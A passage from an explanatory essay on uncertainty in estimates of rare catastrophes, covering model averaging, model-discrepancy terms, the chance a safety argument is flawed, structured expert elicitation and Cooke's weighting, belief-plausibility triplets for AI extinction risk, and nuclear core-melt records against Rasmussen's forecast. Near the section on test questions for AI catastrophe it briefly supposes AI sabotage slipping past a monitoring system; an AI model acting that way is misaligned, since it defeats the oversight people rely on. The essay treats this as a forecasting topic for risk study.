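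The variance between models can also be too small. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, point out that this variance depends on how many models are on the list, how similar they are and what weights they start with. An analyst who lists five near-copies of one model will find very little disagreement between them.

### When no candidate is right

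All 24 O-ring models are generalized linear models, and Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz argue that this whole family is unsuited to forecasts outside the range of the data. Averaging the models can't fix this, because an omitted model starts with zero probability and no data can raise it, so the analyst never learns if that model was right. Including every possible model is impractical too. Ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 1,024 ways, so fully describing the process behind them takes 1,023 separate probabilities, far more than ten observations can determine.

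Statisticians call a problem "M-open" when the true process is not among the candidate models. More data can then make the analyst overconfident. Suppose two models are both wrong, but one typically gives each new observation a probability 5 percent higher than the other does. After 100 observations the better model outweighs the other by about 130 to 1, and after 200 by about 17,000 to 1. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), the weight in such problems eventually settles on the one model closest to the truth, even if that model is far from it. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) adds that the weight concentrates on one model too readily, even when several predict about equally well.

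*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the argument that averaging can help even when every model is wrong, because a mixture can approximate a process that none of the models describes and so predict better than any one of them. Averaging has this benefit only while the weights remain spread across several models.

Stacking is an alternative that does not assume any of the models is true. The analyst holds back each observation in turn and weights the models so that their combination best predicts the held-back observations. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking for a method in which a language model writes the candidate statistical models, because there is no reason to expect any of them to be true. Stacking would have done little for the O-rings, because every flight the analyst could hold back was at 53°F or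 warmer, where the models already agree. If a disaster has never happened, the analyst has no occurrence of it to hold back.

Several models can also all be wrong at once. In 1980, a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran ten leading models of the world oil price. Draper calculates that under the group's reference scenario, the models gave an average of $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90 percent band of $27 to $51 based on how much they disagreed. The actual price was about $13. By then, governments and companies had invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

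Draper repeated the forecast with all twelve of the group's scenarios and an allowance for each model's own forecasting error. The 90 percent range widened to $20 to $92. Draper says that the actual price of $13 was then "by no means out of the question", but it was still below the new forecast's first percentile, which was $14. Averaging over more assumptions reduced the forecast's overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

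Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they do not share. Suppose ten models each have a separate error, typically a factor of 2, and all share another error of a factor of 10. Averaging their outputs on a logarithmic scale shrinks the separate errors to a factor of about 1.25 but does not reduce the shared one. An outsider comparing the ten outputs would see a spread of about a factor of 2 and could easily mistake that for the likely error. Anyone comparing several AI risk models faces the same problem.

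### Correcting one model's output

An analyst who has one preferred model can attach a correction to its output instead of looking for rivals. Zio and Apostolakis (1996), in *Two methods for the structured assessment of model uncertainty by experts*, were concerned with underground stores of radioactive waste. Regulations there require predictions over such long periods and distances that models are hard to validate, so experts have to judge how good they are. With an adjustment factor, the analyst writes

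y = y* × F,

where y* is the preferred model's output and F is an uncertain factor for errors in its form. (An additive version, y = y* + E, suits quantities that do not range over many powers of ten.)

Suppose experts are 90 percent sure that a model's accident frequency is right to within a factor of 10, and think it as likely to be too high as too low. If F, the true frequency divided by the model's, follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its median is 1 but its mean is 2.7, so the mean frequency nearly triples. If the experts are sure only to within a factor of 100, the mean rises fiftyfold. The published range also widens. If doubt about the inputs alone gives a range of a factor of 3 either way, adding an independent factor of 10 for the model's form widens it to a factor of about 13.

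This method needs no rival models or field data, but the experts must be able to judge how wrong the model could be. If they learned the subject from the same model, they may miss what it omits. Analysts can also derive a factor from past forecasts, as space engineers have done for overlooked risks. If the model gives an accident path zero probability, multiplying by F cannot correct the error, because the result is still zero.

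A single factor also assumes that the model is wrong by a similar amount everywhere. Where measurements exist, an analyst can do better by estimating the error from them. Draper gives the example of the speed of light. About every 20 years, physicists accepted a new value that was inconsistent with the error bars on the old one. The error bars covered the random scatter of measurements but left out the bias of each experiment. Adding a term for that bias makes the error bars better calibrated.

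The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a more general version in 2001, for computer models whose errors vary with the conditions. In simplified form,

observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise.

Here η is the computer model's output under conditions x, and δ(x) is the discrepancy, the gap between the model and reality that remains even with the best parameters. The analyst does not know δ but assumes it changes smoothly with x, so a gap measured under one set of conditions is evidence about the gap under similar ones.

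Analysts must also assume how similar conditions need to be for a discrepancy measured in one to inform estimates in another. The coldest flight before *Challenger*'s last launched at 53°F, 22 degrees warmer than the 31°F expected for the planned launch. One common choice sets the correlation between discrepancies d degrees apart at e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ controls how quickly the discrepancy changes with temperature. If ℓ is 10°F, even a perfect measurement of the discrepancy at 53°F would reduce its variance at 31°F by less than 1 percent. If ℓ is 30°F, the same measurement would reduce it by 58 percent. Flights at 53°F and above provide little evidence about which value of ℓ holds at colder temperatures.

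The discrepancy term δ is therefore most useful between or near existing measurements. Even there, the analyst may be unable to tell a wrong parameter from a wrong equation, because both can produce the same gap between prediction and measurement. If nobody has observed the output, as with the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened, δ is just the analyst's prior opinion.

### The chance that the whole argument is flawed

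An error can also lie in the background theory or the arithmetic, outside anything an analyst thought to adjust. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose treating the entire analysis as something that may be unsound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), which is

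P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the report's estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possible flaw adds 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the estimate were 10 percent, adding 1 in a million would make almost no difference.

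Ord and colleagues write the probability that an argument is sound as P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using a flawed theory, because nobody then knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

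Ord and colleagues use error rates in other fields to gauge the chance of a flaw. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics for risk assessments themselves, and many of the errors in other fields were too small to affect a conclusion. Even so, these rates make a flaw rate of one in a billion look highly implausible.

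Ord and colleagues test their approach on the Large Hadron Collider. They also draw on the older Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which critics feared might create "strange matter" that could convert the whole Earth into more of it. An influential analysis used an argument of around 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, records that scientists gave a separate bound of 1 in 10,000 for the same hazard, then changed it to 1 in 100,000 in the second version of their report.

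The New York collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers could exist only on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The safety case was flawed, as Ord and colleagues would have warned, but the flaw did not make the danger greater.

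### Guessing the second term

One objection is that the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both guesses. Ord and colleagues accept this, particularly for the risk given a flaw, which they say people have very little idea of. The total risk depends heavily on that number. With the chance of a flaw held at 1 in 1,000, raising the risk given a flaw from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 raises the total from 2 in a billion to 1 in 10,000.

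But leaving the two numbers out sets the second term to zero, which is also a guess. That means assuming either that the argument cannot be flawed or that a catastrophe could not happen if it were, and few analysts would defend either assumption. The formula therefore gives better reason to doubt the figure of 1 in a billion than to accept 1 in a million instead.

If the argument turns out to be worthless, the reader can base the guess on whatever other evidence there is. For American reactors in 1975, that included the short operating record, which ruled out only melt frequencies above about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. But some flaws leave most of an argument valid. In the invented plant with two emergency pumps, correcting the assumption that the pumps fail independently raised the estimated frequency of the path to core damage a hundredfold, but it was still very low.

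Draper had considered setting aside some probability for an "other" category like Kaplan and Garrick's, but wrote that the problem of how much to set aside and where to put it "has no solution". *Confidence in probabilistic risk assessment* argues against precise probabilities that a model is correct, and proposes that scientists instead state how confident they are in a set of probabilities. For example, an analyst might have modest confidence that a risk lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, and high confidence only that it is below 1 in 10,000.

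A decision-maker can also use the formula in reverse. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at stake, the second term would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 percent. Whether anyone has grounds for believing that is easier to debate than the exact probability of disaster.

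An estimate of 1 in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, so the objection that extra doubt could just as well lower the estimate holds for middling probabilities but not for one this small. Some critics also worry that the reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example rises from 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

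A second argument for safety can reduce the chance that a flaw undermines the whole case. One analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments about black holes. The first was that they would decay at once. The second was that any that did not decay would keep their electric charge. The third was that if they could lose their charge, any able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Suppose two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail one time in a million. If a tenth of the flaws come from a shared source, such as the same theory of gravity, the beta-factor formula used for the two pumps gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that both fail.

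## Expert judgement in place of missing data

Specialists usually rely on judgement to estimate the adjustment factor for a model's errors, or the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Reactor analysts in the 1980s also needed judgement for more ordinary inputs. For example, they had no record of how a containment building behaves when molten fuel breaks out of the reactor vessel. Expert elicitation puts such judgements into a form that outsiders can examine and criticise.

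### The panels of NUREG-1150

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known as NUREG-1150, estimated the risks of five American plants. For an early round of estimates, the project team relied mainly on in-house experts and its own staff. Peer reviewers strongly criticised this, according to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*. The team started again with about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who gave about 1,000 probability distributions. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the new procedure also answered complaints about the lack of a comprehensive uncertainty analysis in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

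The team put a question to experts only if the answer was very uncertain, it mattered to the risk, and widely accepted data could not settle it. It set up seven panels of 3 to 10 people, chose members for recognised expertise, such as refereed publications, and drew them from industry, academia, and the NRC and its contractors. Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, recount that a pump manufacturer's employee, who had a possible conflict of interest, gave one panel useful information about how the pump performed under severe stress but did not sit on the panel.

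Specialists in decision analysis then trained the experts to express what they knew as probability distributions, warned them about overconfidence, and had them practise on almanac questions (general-knowledge questions with known answers). Researchers, plant representatives and other interested parties presented evidence to them, often for several days. Analysts also gave the experts a written description of each question, with suggestions for splitting it into easier parts.

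The experts had between one and four months to prepare, and could use that time to run calculations or look for more data. At a final meeting each explained their methods, and these discussions often led people to change their minds. Each expert gave their estimates in a private session rather than at the meeting, because people in a group tend to drift towards one another's numbers. Two analysts, one trained in elicitation and one familiar with the technical subject, attended each session and also wrote down the expert's reasons.

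Afterwards the staff turned each expert's answers into a probability distribution, averaged the distributions with equal weights, and sent each expert their own results to check. The experts' written reasons later helped analysts at Sandia National Laboratories when they set out to update some of the distributions. The NRC acknowledged that the procedure did not make the results objective. Many inputs were opinions, so the resulting distributions for core damage frequency were also partly opinion.

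### Two earthquake studies and the SSHAC procedure

In the mid-1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) both estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The US Geological Survey had advised the NRC that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Large earthquakes are so rare there that both organisations relied heavily on experts.

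The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's estimates were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. According to a National Research Council panel, Livermore first found that the studies had used different formulas for ground shaking and different cut-offs for the smallest earthquake to include, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock. This explained the gap in the results, but not why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced the different inputs to how each study had questioned its experts. Once the researchers allowed for that, the average estimates differed only by small factors.

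Averaging can give a single expert a lot of influence. Suppose four experts put the frequency of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 per year and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is still 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and 96 percent of it comes from the fifth expert. Livermore published results with and without Expert 5, one of its five ground-motion specialists, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) preferred the results without. Even without Expert 5, Livermore's estimates were more uncertain than those in the EPRI study. According to DOE's *Some Observed Differences and Consistencies* (1992), Livermore's 85th percentile for moderate, high-frequency shaking was 7 to 9 times its median, compared with 3 to 4.5 times in the EPRI study.

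The NRC, the DOE and EPRI then paid for a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to write better rules. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) summarise its work in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*. They concluded that such studies disagreed more often because of how people had run them than because of the science. Experts in earlier studies had met face to face too little, and had often been unsure whether to defend their own theory or judge everyone's.

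SSHAC separates the roles of proponent, who argues for one model, evaluator, who weighs all the models, and integrator, who estimates what the whole informed scientific community would think. In the most elaborate version of the procedure, a small team leads the experts through several workshops and takes responsibility for the combined result. The team asks the experts to agree only on a distribution that fairly represents the range of informed opinion, which Budnitz and colleagues found much easier to achieve than agreement about earthquakes.

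This gives the leaders a principled way to handle an outlier. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. With equal weighting on a panel of five, this view would get 20 percent of the total weight. If the panel agrees that only one seismologist in a hundred would hold it, the leaders can give it a weight of 1 percent. In the example above, that weight would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000.

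The National Research Council panel was impressed by the workshops, though it noted that the full procedure was costly and doubted that experts could judge what their whole community thinks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses the procedure. Its sponsors mainly wanted different organisations applying it to get comparable results, which tests consistency but not accuracy. Winkler and colleagues report that in the European benchmark on a French plant's auxiliary feedwater system, eight teams at first gave failure estimates that differed by up to a factor of 25. When they all used the same fault tree and the same data, the difference almost vanished.

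### Cooke's classical model

Neither procedure tests how well the experts estimate probabilities. Winkler and colleagues reviewed the evidence on this for the NRC, and much of it was discouraging. In one study, ten space scientists each gave 90 percent ranges for eight quantities related to the reliability of space systems. About 8 of the 80 true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 35 did. Weather forecasters did far better, with stated probabilities that matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly in 17,514 forecasts of rain and snow in Chicago. Forecasters make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right, while an expert on reactor meltdowns gets almost no such feedback.

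The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts. In his "classical model", analysts mix the questions they care about with test questions from the same field. The experts do not know the answers to the test questions, but the analysts do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time over many questions. Analysts then calculate two scores for each expert.

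The first is for calibration. Let pᵢ be those expected shares, sᵢ the shares observed over N test questions, and

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

D is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts read this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score rewards narrow ranges. In the simplest case it is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of possible values that lies in interval i. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

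In an invented example, three experts answer ten questions whose true answers lie between 0 and 100, five below 50 and five above. All three always give 50 as their median and differ only in how wide their ranges are.

| Expert | 5th to 95th percentile | True answers outside | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 to 70 | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| B | 45 to 55 | 5 of 10 | 0.014 | 1.76 | 0.02 |
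| C | 20 to 80 | 0 of 10 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

B sounds the best informed, with by far the highest information score, but B's poor calibration score more than offsets it. With a cut-off of 0.05, B gets no weight, A gets about three-quarters and C about a quarter. Under equal weights, B's narrow ranges would have counted for a third of the result.

### Whether the weights work on new questions

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies carried out since 2006. Cooke's weights beat equal weights on the test questions in 32 of them, but this is an easy test because Cooke's weights had been fitted to the answers to those same questions. A better test would use the quantities the studies set out to estimate, but their true values rarely become known.

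Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80 percent of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. The advantage came from narrower ranges, which gave the weighted forecasts about twice the information score of the equally weighted ones. Their calibration score, however, was only about three-quarters as high, which makes Cooke's weights a questionable choice for an analyst who mainly fears underestimating a disaster.

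Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and Cooke's weights did better in 42 of the studies. On new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for Cooke's weights and 0.54 for equal weights. They consider the loss modest, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts, so some experts are better at this than others. The differences matter because Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

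Cooke invented the method and is an author of all three papers. Other researchers got more mixed results from older studies. Robert Clemen found that the weights performed better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests were biased against the weights because they removed one question at a time. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for that same question.

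Even when analysts weight all experts equally, the way they average the estimates affects the result. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the true number was 200. Averaging the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result gave a figure close to 200. Across 570 such questions, errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as errors from averaging distributions. When a survey asks each AI expert for only a single number, analysts have no distributions to average and must use the less accurate method.

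The evidence for Cooke's weights also comes entirely from test questions. It shows that experts who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others, but not that they do well on questions nobody can check. Winkler and colleagues report that weather forecasters, who are very good at predicting rain, gave poorly calibrated ranges for average temperatures several days ahead and for total rainfall over five days. So an expert's calibration can depend on the task even within one subject. The analyst's choice of test questions also influences how much weight each expert gets. If a panel estimating containment failure had to answer questions about pump records, the weight could go to the pump specialists.

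Another weakness is that test questions may depend on one another. When eleven atmospheric scientists each answered 36 questions about how gases disperse, none was perfectly calibrated by the usual statistical test. Cooke himself warned that the answers were related, so the 36 questions provided much less evidence than 36 independent ones would have. Writing good test questions also takes work, and Hanea and Nane call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

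The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is less demanding. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The group then sees everyone's answers without names and discusses the reasons behind them. Each expert estimates again in private, and the analysts average these second estimates, usually with equal weights. Unlike in NUREG-1150, experts see one another's numbers, but nobody has to defend a first estimate in public or reach agreement. Analysts can add test questions if they have them.

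### Test questions for AI catastrophe

Many forecasts about AI can be checked quickly, such as how models will score on a benchmark or how much revenue developers will earn. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, did as badly as the general public, and both groups' forecasts were far too low. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that in July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the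 end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

On this record, an analyst would give AI experts more weight than superforecasters on questions about AI progress. In one study, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The record is weak evidence that this estimate is also too low, because the forecasts Todd scored are related, like the questions about dispersing gases. Benchmarks and revenue both rise when AI improves faster than expected, so anyone who guessed the general pace correctly would look skilled on dozens of questions.

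Catastrophe also depends on things a progress forecast leaves out, such as who would misuse a model, how well defences work and how governments respond. Faster progress could raise the risk by leaving less time to prepare, or lower it by improving those defences. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a group of sceptical forecasters who put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and a concerned group who put it at 25 percent. The sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow, while the concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Todd's findings are some evidence against the sceptics' view that such changes are slow, but they have little bearing on whether long theoretical arguments are reliable.

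Waiting will not settle the disagreement soon either. If each group spread its estimated risk evenly over 75 years, the concerned group would put the chance of avoiding extinction in the first ten years at about 96 percent, and the sceptics would put it at almost 100 percent. Ten years without extinction would therefore shift the odds between the two views by only about 4 percent.

Better test questions would cover the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Experts could estimate how many novices in an upcoming trial will complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help, how often a monitoring system will miss a planted act of sabotage, or how long companies will take to repair a newly discovered kind of software flaw. The set should include questions on which the reassuring answer might well be right, so that habitual pessimists do not score well by default. Because the answers depend on different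 things, a good score would be harder to get by luck.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds models of AI harm, has already asked experts to estimate the probabilities of intermediate steps. But Jackson and colleagues say that well-calibrated expert estimates are hard to get for such models. No test question covers the last step, from a successful attack or an uncontrolled system to a disaster on a scale nobody has seen.

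### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that asking experts for a single probability is part of the problem. A die with three visible sides and three hidden ones illustrates why. One visible side has a star and the other two are blank. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. All three hidden sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The difference between the two, 3/6, is ignorance.

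Lohn wants experts on AI to report three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn then gets a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, leaving out ignorance. A 25 percent chance of extinction could therefore come from an expert who reports (0.25, 0.75, 0) and thinks they know everything relevant, or from one who reports (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) and thinks they know almost nothing. The difference is useful to a government deciding whether to pay for more research, because new evidence might change the second expert's estimate a great deal but not the first's.

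The two groups whose estimates differed 250-fold might still agree about the evidence for extinction. The triplets (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) have the same Belief but give probabilities of 0.1 and 25 percent. If these triplets described their views, the groups would differ only about the evidence against extinction and how much they do not know. This is hypothetical, since nobody asked the groups about this.

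Combining experts is harder. Lohn takes two who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe and shows how much depends on what the rest of each answer means and which mathematical rule the analyst uses:

| The rest of each answer means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
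| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts 30 percent reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts 30 percent reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the first row, evidence of catastrophe is absent only if both experts lack it, so Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. In the second and third rows, the experts partly contradict each other. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest.

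Asking the experts what they meant would settle which rows apply, but both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Under the first row's rule, ten experts who were each 15 percent certain and otherwise ignorant would produce a combined Belief of 80 percent, even if they had all read the same paper. Lohn suggests a formula that works more like an average for experts who share their evidence, and concedes that the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming.

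The gap between Belief and Plausibility can leave a decision-maker unable to tell whether a precaution is worth its price. Suppose a star would cost a player $60. With between one and four stars on the die, the expected loss is between $10 and $40, so insurance is worth buying at $5 but not at $50. At $15, Belief and Plausibility don't settle the question. A probability of 1/3 gives an expected loss of $20, which would justify buying, but only if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. For the second of the two experts who gave a 25 percent chance of extinction, the gap runs from 0.1 to 99.7 percent, which would leave the decision open for almost any precaution. Lohn adds that after analysts combine estimates from conflicting experts, Belief and Plausibility may not be valid limits on the probability.

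Triplets are also harder to check against events. Analysts can score a forecaster's probabilities once enough events have happened or failed to happen, but there is no comparably simple way to show that an expert should have reported an ignorance of 0.4 instead of 0.7. Lohn accepts that triplets may prove less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have had more practice in giving, and defends them mainly as a clearer way to think and communicate about risk. He wants policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. Most of the gain in clarity comes from those two questions. If experts write down their reasons, as they did for NUREG-1150, readers can judge the evidence themselves without using the combination rules.

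## Nuclear forecasts compared with accidents and near misses

In 1975 Norman Rasmussen's team forecast that American reactors would have about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares this forecast with the worldwide accident record. It counts three accidents that melted fuel in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast rate.

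Bad luck could produce a gap of that size. At the forecast rate, 15,000 reactor-years should bring an average of μ = 15,000/20,000 = 0.75 accidents. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of exactly k of them is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!, which is the Poisson distribution. The chance of three or more is then

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2) ≈ 0.04.

If the forecast were correct, there would be about a 4 percent chance of seeing three or more accidents. This is moderate evidence against the forecast. Three accidents are about seven times as likely at a true rate of 1 in 5,000 as at 1 in 20,000, so someone with good prior reasons to trust the study could still attribute them to bad luck. Rasmussen's team had also allowed for an error of about a factor of five in either direction, and the observed rate is just inside that range.

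The date of the comparison also matters, because analysts tend to make it soon after an accident, when the forecast looks worst. Just after Chernobyl, the world had seen two core melts in about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the forecast rate. If the forecast was right, the chance of at least that many was below 2 percent. By the end of 2010, years without another melt had raised that chance to 16 percent, and Fukushima then cut it to 4 percent. There has been no melt since, the total has reached roughly 21,000 reactor-years, and the same calculation now gives 9 percent. Benjamin and colleagues give weight to the bad early years and conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's estimate.

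### What counts as a core melt

The choice of events affects the result more than the extra years do. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, add a 1967 accident at a power reactor near Dumfries in Scotland. Their four accidents by the end of 2011 give a rate of 1 in 3,700, with a 95 percent interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548, which excludes Rasmussen's figure. (Their central rate also implied about 1.8 further melts by the end of 2026. None has happened, which had about a 17 percent chance.)

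Others count reactors instead of accidents, so Fukushima counts three times. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five, including only commercial reactors in which at least 1 percent of the core melted. The physicist Suvrat Raju counts eight by adding two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. In the 1969 accident at Saint-Laurent, about 50 kilograms of fuel melted out of more than 100 tons. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the fuel at Greifswald overheated without melting.

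| Events counted | Number | Chance of at least this many in 15,000 reactor-years | In 21,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 4% | 9% |
| The same, plus Dumfries | 4 | 0.7% | 2% |
| Reactors with at least 1% of the core melted | 5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Reactors with any notable fuel damage | 8 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 70,000 |

All the probabilities in the table assume that Rasmussen's figure was right. Counting the three Fukushima reactors separately makes sense for estimating how often a reactor is lost, since each also contributed its years of operation to the total. But the Poisson formula requires independent events, and a single tsunami knocked out the cooling of all three. The probabilities for five and eight reactors are therefore too low, which overstates the evidence against the forecast.

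Rasmussen's team studied only American reactors, which had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. The team's 1975 forecast implied 0.19 accidents over that period and a 17 percent chance of at least one. Siu and colleagues use the same record to calculate a 90 percent range for the American rate of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. This range includes both the 1975 forecast and a rate ten times higher.

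### Raju's test of the manufacturers' figures

Manufacturers of newer reactors publish much lower core damage frequencies than Rasmussen's. Areva's figure for its EPR is about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year, and Westinghouse's for its AP1000 is about 1 in 2 million. The Indian operator of two Russian-built reactors at Kudankulam gives 1 in 10 million. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, asks how likely it is that the true rate is this low, given eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years.

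He starts by treating every possible rate λ as equally likely. After n accidents in T reactor-years, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density

p(λ | n, T) = T(λT)ⁿe^(−λT) / n!.

The area under this curve below a manufacturer's figure is the probability that the true rate is at least that low. For the EPR, that probability is about 5 in 10²⁴, or 3 in 10¹⁸ if Fukushima is counted as one accident. Even if the risk fell exponentially as the industry gained experience, by up to 50 times in all, Raju finds that the probability is only about 1 in 10¹¹ with Fukushima counted once. He concludes that PRA's methodology is seriously flawed.

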